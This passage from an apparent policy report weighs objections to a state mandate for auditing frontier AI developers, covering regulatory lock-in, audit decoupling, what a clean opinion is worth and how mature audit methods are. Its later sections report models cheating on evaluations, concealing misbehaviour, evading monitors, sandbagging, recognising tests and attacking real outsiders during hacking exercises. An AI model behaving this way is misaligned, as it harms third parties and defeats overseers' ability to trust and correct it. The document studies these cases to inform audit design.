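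Waiting is worth more if people use the time to compare methods. In a model by the economist Robin Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Buyers acting separately may settle too soon on whichever technology they tried first, while a central planner would value the experiments for their own sake. That suggests a mandate under which auditors use different methods and publish enough for others to compare the results. However, reports on different developers would be harder to compare, at least for the first few years.

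The strength of the lock-in objection depends on how a method that the law fixes now compares with the one that voluntary practice would establish in the meantime. The objection is strong if the law names a specific method while voluntary practice still varies, and much weaker if the law leaves the method open or developers are already converging on one.

### Checks for claims 2 and 3

For claim 2, that the mandate makes today's methods the standard:

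1. Find what fixes the method. If none of the seven routes in the table does, claim 2 fails.
2. Ask what happens to an auditor who uses a better method alone. Claim 2 is stronger if that auditor faces a penalty, loses a legal defence or produces a report that the regulator won't accept.
3. Compare the mandate with voluntary practice. If auditors would have settled on the same method anyway, the mandate isn't what locked it in.

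For claim 3, that replacement is slower than improvement:

4. Identify who has to agree to a change, and look up how long those bodies took over their last comparable revision.
5. Estimate how often a clearly better audit method appears.
6. Check whether anyone pays auditors more for finding more. If nobody does, better methods may sit unused even where the law allows them.
7. Look for a feasible remedy, such as a review date, a reference to current editions or a power to order a joint switch. If the law has one and someone is likely to use it, claim 3 is weak. If a remedy was available and the legislature left it out, the loss is of the avoidable kind that the objection needs.

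## How to tell whether an audit has come apart from the risk

The box-ticking argument depends on claim 4, that companies and auditors satisfy the audit criteria without changing the risk. Accounting scholars and sociologists have described several ways this can happen. Distinguishing them helps because the fix for one can make another worse.

### How checking turns into a ritual

Michael Power set out his argument in a 1994 chapter and then in a book, *The audit society* (1999), first published in 1997. He wrote mainly about Britain, where the word "audit" had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental policy.

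His argument begins with people who have to answer for something they can't watch. Shareholders can't follow managers around, so they pay an auditor to check the accounts. British ministers had a similar problem after they gave public bodies more control over their own affairs but still wanted to steer them from the centre. Auditors seemed to let them do both.

Much of what a hospital or university does leaves no record that an outsider could check, so the organisation has to produce one. Power called this "making things auditable". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites the idea and argues that developers should build auditability into the way they make AI systems. Power was more worried about how record-keeping changes the work. Suppose a developer's safety researchers decide whether a model is dangerous by arguing about its behaviour for a week. An auditor can't check those arguments, so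 the company introduces a form with twelve risk scores and a signature. The form might improve the decision if the arguments were careless, but filling it in might also take up the time the researchers had used to argue.

Auditors can't check every decision a large organisation makes, so they check whether it has a system for checking itself. Power wrote in his 1994 chapter that auditors inspect this system "rather than the real time practices of the auditee". Maltby (2007) quotes this passage in *There is no such thing as audit society*, which attacks the chapter. An auditor may confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reporting surgical errors without learning how many errors its surgeons make.

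The report then reassures people, whether or not the auditor could have found anything. Power pointed out that the public expects much more from an audit than auditors provide, and he thought both auditors and regulators benefited from this gap. Auditors can charge fees that match those expectations, and regulators can point to the audits as proof that they are supervising. Outsiders seldom find out whether an audit worked, and if they are still anxious, they ask for more audits.

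In the book, Power described two ways an audit can fail. Either a compliance department deals with the auditor while everyone else works as before, or people reorganise their work around what the auditor can count. Critics of frontier AI audits mostly worry about the first. The second could do more damage, though, if researchers stopped investigating a model's odd behaviour because the investigation produced nothing they could show the auditor.

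### The case against Power

Maltby first objects that Power never defines an audit. Power wrote that how people use the idea matters more than what audits "really" are. She replies that anything called an audit then becomes evidence for his thesis, and gives as examples a gym's audit of its customers' muscles and a school project in which pupils audit their snacks. Her criticism is fair, and it also applies to the AI debate. A check of whether a committee met and a measurement of toxic fumes are both audits, but only the measurement can detect the hazard directly.

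She also accuses Power of an "aversion to empirics". In 2004, Christopher Hood and colleagues studied public management in eight countries and found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called Power's thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by their outcome, as when someone studies only empty audits and concludes that audits are empty.

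Some audits find dangers. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal hazards to workers at a factory in Vietnam that made shoes for Nike, although Nike was paying for the audit. Maltby adds that charities and trade unions keep asking for environmental audits and companies keep resisting them, which suggests that the audits sometimes find something. She also describes the cotton companies of Oldham in Lancashire, whose small shareholders in the mid-19th century appointed auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the audited accounts, which local newspapers printed. The large investors who later bought them out preferred inside knowledge to audits.

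These examples refute the idea that audits are always rituals, but they are too few to show how often audits work. The Nike case also gives Power some support. The company had commissioned the report for its own use, and the public learned of it only because someone leaked it. An audit can therefore find a serious danger without informing outsiders who might act on it.

Maltby ends by calling the complaints about audit "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable", mostly from professionals who want people to trust them. A supporter of SB 315 could say the same about the trade associations, though people who resent an audit may still be right that it doesn't work.

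### What Power has changed since

Power revisited the thesis in a 2000 essay, *The Audit Society: Second Thoughts*, and again in 2003, when he conceded that the evidence of harm was incomplete. He proposed that researchers focus on finding more evidence of "negative consequences". Maltby pointed out that this would make the selection problem worse.

*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics had found in the book: it relied too much on Britain, tended to sample on the dependent variable, and had no theory of how the effects of auditing persist. Power answered the third criticism with a model of the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an auditor trace a result back to its source. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that people who produce such trails learn to see their work as something that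 needs a trail, and so keep producing them even while they complain.

The same article concludes that accounting and auditing are "not inherently value-subverting" and may add value. Whether a particular audit adds value depends on what the audit trail leads people to do. For instance, an engineer who has to record why she overrode a safety test may think harder before overriding it. Anyone who cites Power against audit mandates should mention this conclusion, because he no longer supports the claim that auditing is hollow by nature.

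Power's latest work, *Theorizing the economy of traces* (2022), starts from the fact that organisations once had to create records for the auditor but now constantly produce digital traces of all kinds. A frontier developer likewise logs its training runs and tests, whether or not an auditor is coming. That makes its work easier to observe than a hospital's was in 1994, provided the auditor can access the logs independently.

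Power (2026), in *Auditability in the digital age*, doubts that auditors will stay independent of the companies they audit. Because companies run on algorithms, auditors have to use algorithms too, and he fears that the audit will become one more app attached to the company's systems. The evidence would then no longer be independent of the company, and the human auditor would merely look after the software. The essay presents what Power calls provocations and no data, but his worry fits frontier AI unusually well. An auditor who asks a developer's own model to search the developer's logs relies on the company for both the evidence and its interpretation.

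### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists have broken the problem into parts that are easier to test. In their 1977 paper *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the law requires them or the public expects them, and that doing so gains them legitimacy and resources. For example, a company might hire economists whose analyses nobody reads. The analyses still reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as evidence that they acted prudently.

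Such structures can get in the way of the work, so organisations keep the two apart, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They didn't regard it as fraud, since staff often work hard outside the formal structure to make things turn out well, and they took no position on whether it was harmful overall. They expected it mostly where results are hard to judge. An education, for example, is much harder to inspect than a car. Catastrophic risk is harder still, because a developer with poor safeguards will usually get through the year without a catastrophe, just like a developer with good ones.

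Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two kinds of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In one of them, policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but doesn't carry it out. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied large American corporations that announced programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when outsiders were pressing them to show control over managers. Some bought the shares, while others left the programmes largely symbolic. Researchers could detect the gap by comparing the announced programmes with what the companies spent.

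In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted the cost of future care instead of medical need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the algorithm's scores would have found nothing wrong.

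Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more serious problem today, because organisations are under growing pressure to do what their policies promise. They expect it to make internal structures more complicated, keep organisations reforming themselves, and divert resources from their main goals. NetChoice's complaint that audits would take money from safety research describes such a diversion. The theory makes the complaint plausible, but someone would still have to measure how much money moves and what it would otherwise have bought.

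Either gap can arise without bad faith. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, used 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, some gaps were deliberate and others emerged unplanned. Claim 4 can therefore be true even if developers are sincere, so a critic of an audit mandate doesn't have to prove that they are cynical.

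Legislators may not be sincere either. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption in this research that they do. If a legislature mainly wants to be seen to act, an audit that changes nothing may suit it. One sign of its intent is whether it has paid for anyone to read the audit reports.

### A developer that writes its own criteria

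Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model's ability to break into computer networks before release, and to restrict access if the model succeeds at more than 20% of the tasks.

Policy–practice decoupling could occur if engineers test a model in March, train it further in April and release it in May without retesting it. An auditor who only reads documents would accept the test report because it predates the release, but one who compares the tested and released versions would find that they differ. Governance audits are well suited to finding this kind of gap, as long as the auditor can examine more than documents.

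Now suppose the engineers test the right version but give it little time and no useful software tools. The model succeeds at 8% of the tasks, and the company releases it without restrictions. An attacker with better tools gets the same model to succeed at 40%. The company has kept every promise, so an auditor who checks compliance with the framework has no breach to report. Someone has to run a better model evaluation or judge whether the framework is adequate to find this means–ends gap, and the Illinois audit duty requires neither.

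A stricter auditor can widen this gap. If auditors become good at catching broken promises, the easiest way for a developer to avoid a bad report is to promise less. "We will test every model" becomes "we will test models where appropriate". The company's practice then matches its policy because the policy is weaker, and the number of clean reports rises. Section 10 limits this by setting some requirements for the framework, and a developer that publishes a weaker one may face awkward questions from journalists and rivals. But readers couldn't detect the change from the audit report alone.

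The choice of auditor affects both gaps. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) looked at who audits online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and warned that ambitious research ideas could lose out to the "standardising grip" of traditional auditors or be diluted by subcontracting and tight deadlines. In frontier AI, an accounting firm would probably be better at tracing who approved a release, while a specialist testing firm would be better at noticing that a test was too easy. A developer that hires only the accounting firm is likely to get a good check of whether it followed its policy, but a poor check of the policy itself.

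### When companies' habits become the legal standard

Companies can also influence what the law counts as compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this legal endogeneity, and her evidence comes from employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work in general terms, so employers had to work out how to show that they complied. They introduced grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies, which lawyers and judges gradually came to treat as signs of compliance. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, and a complaints procedure is the usual evidence of that.

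*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to such structures, and eventually inferred from their presence that the employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the plaintiff's legal theory required them to rule on something they couldn't observe.

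Some of the procedures may have worked, so increasing deference doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's 2016 book, leaves the question of when symbolic structures might be effective to future research. The 2011 study is good evidence that courts can confuse having a procedure with obeying the law, but it doesn't show how much discrimination resulted.

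The Illinois law lets developers shape the standard they are judged by, through their own frameworks and the "best practices" they help establish. The employers Edelman studied needed decades to persuade judges to accept their internal procedures as a measure of compliance, but the statute itself gives frontier developers much of this. Courts and officials also can't observe catastrophic risk directly, and Edelman and colleagues found the most deference in that kind of situation. On the other hand, a state government suing a developer has more clout than a dismissed employee suing an employer.

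### How this differs from Goodhart's law

People often explain box-ticking with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. In its popular version, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart's law is narrower than decoupling, because it applies only to measures that worked before they became targets. The health algorithm isn't an example, since cost was a poor measure of need from the start.

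The table uses the hacking test from the imaginary framework to separate Goodhart's law from the other failures.

| Failure | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | The developer skips the test or tests the wrong version | Compare the records with the released model |
| Means–ends decoupling | The developer runs the test as promised, but scores never reflected the danger | Compare the scores with those from harder, independent tests |
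| Goodhart's law | Scores reflected the danger until the developer trained its models to stay below 20% | Use new tests that the developer hasn't seen |
| Ritual verification | The auditor confirms that a testing procedure exists and looks no further | Read what the auditor actually examined |
| Legal endogeneity | Officials accept the existence of a testing programme as proof of compliance | Check whether their decisions discuss the results |

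Secret, frequently changed tests are a good way to counter Goodhart's law, but they don't help if the developer runs them on the wrong model. Closer supervision of the developer's staff would prevent that, but it wouldn't improve a test that is too easy. An auditor can accurately and honestly compute a prescribed ratio, as New York City requires for hiring software, without anyone knowing whether the ratio measures the harm.

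### What a clean opinion is worth

All of these failures make an auditor less likely to find a serious fault, so they reduce how much reassurance a clean opinion should give. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for audits of frontier developers.

Of 1,000 hypothetical developers facing an audit, 200 have a serious fault, such as a safeguard that doesn't work, so the chance of a fault before the audit is 20%. Auditors raise a false alarm for 10% of the other 800, which leaves 720 sound developers with clean opinions.

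If the auditors find 90% of the faults, they miss 20. Of the 740 clean opinions, 20 then belong to faulty developers, or about 2.7%. If they find only 15%, they miss 170, and 170 of the 890 clean opinions are wrong, or about 19%. In general, if p is the chance of a fault beforehand, d the share of faults that auditors find and f the false-alarm rate, the chance of a fault after a clean opinion is

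p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

| Share of faults found | Chance of a fault after a clean opinion | Chance of a fault after an adverse opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% | 69% |
| 50% | 12% | 56% |
| 15% | 19% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, auditors object to faulty and sound developers equally often, so their opinion carries no information. An audit that finds 15% of faults is only slightly better, and repeating it doesn't help much. After five clean opinions in a row, the chance that a fault had been there all along would still be about 16%, even if each audit had an independent chance of finding it. Auditors who use the same method every year will probably keep missing the same fault, so the real figure would be higher.

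A weak audit does harm when readers mistake it for a strong one. They believe a developer with a clean opinion has a 2.7% chance of a serious fault, when the chance is about 19%. A regulator that inspects any developer with more than a 10% chance of a serious fault would inspect all 1,000 if there were no audits. If it trusts the weak audits, it skips the 890 developers with clean opinions, 170 of which have serious faults.

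But this harm arises only if the regulator would otherwise have inspected, so when the alternative is no mandate, claim 5 depends on whether it would have. Suppose that other checks, such as inspections, outside testing and whistle-blowers, would catch 30% of faults regardless of what the auditor finds. Adding an audit that catches 15% then reduces the total caught only if a clean opinion makes the other checks more than about 41% less effective. If the other checks would catch just 10%, adding the weak audit increases the total even if everyone abandons them. This comparison ignores the expense of the audits and the 80 false alarms. A critic who argues that a weak audit is worse than none should therefore name the checks it would displace and say how good they are.

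Readers can't calculate any of this without the detection rate, which a clean report doesn't include. Someone has to measure it separately, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many the auditors find.

### Checks for claim 4

These checks continue the list for claims 2 and 3. A single bad sign may have an innocent explanation, so it is better to look at several over more than one year.

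8. Look at what the auditor examined. Claim 4 is stronger if the auditor saw only documents and interviews that the company arranged, and weaker if the auditor chose samples from the systems in use.
9. Count the commitments in the framework that the developer could break. The fewer there are, the less a clean opinion means.
10. Compare the framework before and after each audit. Clean opinions mean less if the commitments have become vaguer.
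11. Ask whether any audit told the developer something it didn't already know, and whether it then repaired a safeguard or delayed a release. Years of clean opinions are ambiguous, because sound developers and weak auditors both produce them.
12. Find out whose tools and data the auditor used. An auditor who relies on the developer's software to select the evidence may miss whatever the software leaves out.
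13. Look for a test of the policy itself. If independent testers break through the safeguards of a developer with a clean opinion, either the audit missed a fault or the framework required too little.
14. See what readers do with the reports. If officials ask follow-up questions and keep up their other checks, a weak audit does limited harm. If they cancel an inspection because of a clean opinion, they are relying on a detection rate that someone should be able to show them.

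## How to tell whether frontier AI audit methods are immature

Claim 1 is that the methods auditors can use on frontier developers today are immature. NetChoice said this about frontier safety in general, but an audit mandate can ask for several different kinds of check, and some of them are much older than others. An auditor might have to find out:

- whether the developer has the documents it promised and followed them
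- whether its internal controls work
- whether its security holds
- what its models can do
- whether the models behave in use as they did in tests

A governance audit mostly consists of checks on documents and controls. Capabilities and behaviour need model evaluations, and security needs some of each.

### What makes a method mature

These checks for claim 1 continue the earlier list. Apply them separately to each job the mandate gives the auditor.

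15. **Validity.** Find out whether the result tracks what it is supposed to measure. The best evidence is a trial in which someone already knows the right answer.
16. **Agreement.** Ask whether two auditors with the same access would reach the same result. If they wouldn't, the result depends partly on whom the developer hires.
17. **Useful lifetime.** Find out how long the method keeps working before models outgrow it or developers learn to pass it.

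The lock-in objection is about tests that no longer work, a problem auditors can't solve by running them again. Rerunning a test does help when a finding is out of date because the developer has changed the model, which is the problem Brundage and colleagues warned about.

### Documents and controls

Checking documents is the oldest of these jobs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates internal auditing as a discipline to the 1930s. Its methods are valid for the narrow question of whether a company did what it said it would. Two auditors should nearly always agree on whether a test report predates a release. They will agree less often on whether a developer tested "where appropriate", because the promise is vague, and a better audit method wouldn't fix that.

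These methods also last. Gomez and colleagues judged that governance audits go out of date slowly, audits of the technical systems around a model at a medium rate, and audits of the model itself quickly. They did not measure these rates, but the reasoning is sensible. A company seldom changes its rules on who can approve a release, while people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. In the same paper, they put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover about three releases.

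The main weakness is that auditors have had little practice on frontier developers. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that any outside assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers' records may also be poor. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes AI documentation as often incomplete, partly because developers find it slow and regard it as optional. Poor records make an unfavorable report more likely, but they don't make the method immature, because an auditor who finds no record of a promised test can report that the record is missing.

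Internal controls are harder to check, because the auditor has to establish both that they exist and that they work. For an ordinary control, such as a rule that two people must approve access to an unreleased model, the auditor can sample cases and look for exceptions. Frontier developers also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and a sample of alerts doesn't show what the monitor missed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which its model Mythos 5 justified an attack with faulty reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the attack, because it would have read that justification.

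METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught its model GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. But if later models seemed to misbehave less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade the monitors. It said that traditional pre-release tests can't rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

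### Security, and tests that reached real organisations

Auditors have well-established ways to check ordinary corporate security, and frontier developers already hold common certifications such as ISO and SOC 2. Audit methods are less developed for the threats that worry people most about frontier AI, such as a foreign intelligence service stealing a model or a model attacking the company that runs it.

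Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what work AI security needed. The respondents ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. They ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired attackers test the defences, second in cost-effectiveness. Experts would be unlikely to rank this work so highly if it were already finished. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such services, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge the company's market.

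Several evaluations in 2026 also went wrong because the testers had not contained the models. Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in July. METR found in an August investigation that about 700 OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

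Even the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a specialist government body, made this kind of mistake. In July it found that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute report that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press for its approval.

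The remedies are mostly ordinary security practice, such as tighter isolation and live monitoring, and AISI says it has since improved both. So these incidents are stronger evidence that evaluators were careless than that nobody knows how to do the work. They also add a risk to claim 5. Critics usually cite cost and false assurance as the drawbacks of a mandate, but a law that requires many more hacking tests, some by inexperienced firms, could also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A governance audit doesn't carry this risk because the auditor needn't run the model.

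### How long capability tests last

The immaturity claim is much stronger for tests of what a model can do. Three well-known tests of mathematics and programming had short useful lives:

| Test | Start | End | Useful lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Launched in July 2025 | Models solved nearly all of it by September 2026 | About 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Launched in August 2024 | OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | About 18 months |
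| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 | OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 | About 5 months |

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at launch, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the test was partly invalid even while it was still hard.

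SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had appeared in the models' training data. Because faulty checks lower scores and leaked problems raise them, it is unclear whether a given score is too high or too low.

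These lifetimes may be shorter than average, because people talk most about the tests that failed. General tests of mathematics and coding could also expire faster than tests of a specific danger, such as helping someone make a weapon.

Agreement can fail even while a test is in use. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

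| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Two auditors with identical data could therefore differ by a factor of about 24. A law could make them agree by prescribing one scoring rule, but that wouldn't make the number more valid, and METR doesn't regard any of the three as robust. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a much narrower range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR has since revised its tasks, so the estimates themselves aren't comparable, but the uncertainty grew as models approached the limits of the tests.

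METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. A specialist can work around a broken test this way if the law allows it. But a second auditor would have trouble repeating the work, because METR did it under a confidentiality agreement.

### A law that named a test in 2025

Suppose a legislature had passed a mandate in July 2025 that named FrontierMath Tier 4 and SWE-bench Verified, with the first audits due in January 2028, as in Illinois. By then, models would have been able to solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 for 16 months, and OpenAI would have dropped SWE-bench Verified 23 months earlier. Unless the law accepted corrected editions, auditors would also have to use the original FrontierMath problems, including the faulty ones.

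The harm would depend on how the law used the scores. If a high score triggered extra safeguards, nearly every frontier model would trigger them, which is clumsy but cautious. If the law only required developers to run the tests and publish the scores, they would pay each year for results that no longer distinguished between models. The worst case is a law that treats a low score as evidence of safety, because a test that rejects correct answers makes low scores more likely.

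The long preparation time that trade associations wanted would make a test named in the law more likely to become obsolete before anyone used it. Illinois allowed about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, and none of the three tests in the table clearly lasted longer than that. If the Act had named a new test with a similar lifetime, the test would have been nearly useless by the first audit. The Act avoids this problem by naming no test, but the problem could return if auditors came to treat a particular test as "best practice" and kept using it after it had stopped working.

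### Blind exercises with planted behaviours

An auditor may also have to look for behaviour that a model doesn't show openly. Researchers test whether auditors can find it by training a model to misbehave in a known way and giving it to people who don't know what the behaviour is. Like a seeded fault, this measures validity directly.

In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to conceal an objective, and three of four teams found it. Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and ran the exercise thousands of times.

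Researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained four versions of a model for each, 56 models in all. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which sent the model many varied prompts and collected its continuations, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of training and 22.2% for the hardest, where most tools did worse than plain chat. An auditor wouldn't know which type a real frontier model resembled.

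Tools that read the model's internal activity, which require much deeper access, were less successful than the best prompting tools. Deep access could still help, because the agent often had useful evidence and failed to interpret it. But a law that grants auditors this access won't achieve much if they don't know how to use it.

These success rates can go into the earlier formula for what a clean opinion is worth, with the same made-up assumptions of a 20% initial chance of a fault and a 10% false-alarm rate. A clean opinion lowers the chance of a fault to about 15% if the auditor finds 35.5% of faults, and to about 10% if the auditor finds 58%. The false-alarm rate has to be assumed because every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so there were no sound models on which to measure it. The agent ran on a fairly small model, so a skilled human might do better.

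Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an AI agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores were enough to identify only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual transcripts got lost among about 2,100 of them.

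This is good news, but it is limited because there were only three saboteurs and the researchers hadn't trained them to hide. An auditor who catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time. In a harder exercise, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a team looking for models that concealed their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two of five once it could also train them.

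### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

A test can be a valid way to find dangerous behaviour and still be a poor forecast of how often it will happen. Anthropic says that its tests for harmful actions by AI agents look for the most concerning things a model might try, and don't measure how likely the model is to get the opportunity in the real world.

The best evidence on forecasting comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the count with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

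When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But it had trouble predicting exact rates. It predicted that one form of cheating would occur 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. On average, it also did no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, although the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that it would. An outside auditor could try the method with public chat records, which gave weaker but still useful predictions.

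This approach suits common misbehaviour. Frontier safety laws are about catastrophes, which are rare, and simple arithmetic limits what a clean test can prove about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security firm's laboratory, works it out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model produces harmful output at rate p or at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds of the worse possibility are multiplied by

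[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark, and a harm rate of 1 in 100, this comes to about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds almost 14-fold. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 it is 0.77, which is barely evidence at all. The number of prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold rises as the harm becomes rarer:

| Harm rate | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 |
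| 1 in 1,000 | About 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 460,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 4.6 million |

A popular model answers far more than a million prompts a day, so even the rarest harm in the table would occur regularly. Skilled testers can do better than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur describes an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. But measuring those two rates requires models already known to be safe or unsafe, as in the blind exercises.

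### Models that notice the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the phenomenon in 37 open models.

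The effect of test awareness on behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI systems that control robots, found that one model acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Yet the study found no systematic influence on outcomes overall, and in one episode a model decided that the test called for the unsafe action and performed it.

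AISI had the same difficulty when it followed up its July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and Anthropic's later models in 1% or less. The later models also recognised much more often that their own conduct was under test, so the researchers couldn't tell whether they were safer or just more aware of being tested.

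GPT-6 Astra raised the opposite problem. It attacked in 32% of runs, but it might have done so because it believed nobody would be hurt, since in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Asking a model about its intentions isn't a reliable substitute for observing its behavior. In reconstructions of the July incident, most of the models tested often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

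Developers can partly check whether their safety evaluations are valid by comparing how often a model's output mentions being in a test during those evaluations and during ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. If the rates are similar, the evaluations are probably realistic. But this works only while a model's suspicions appear in its output. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt says that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised who was talking to them, but that this is no longer visible in newer ones.

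### Where the immaturity claim holds

| Job | Validity | Agreement | Useful lifetime | Is the method immature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good for whether the developer kept its promises | Probably good if the promises are definite | Years | No |
| Internal controls | Good for approvals and access rights, doubtful for AI monitors | Little evidence from frontier developers | Probably years, except for AI monitors | Partly |
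| Security | Good for ordinary threats, weaker for states and for the developer's own models | Experts still want common protocols | Longer for basic controls than for attack methods | Partly |
| Capabilities | Good while a test is hard, sound and free of cheating | Poor if scoring rules differ | 5 to 18 months in the three examples | Yes |
| Behaviour in use | Fair for common misbehaviour, poor for rare or hidden harm | Mixed | Uncertain, because models increasingly notice tests | Yes |

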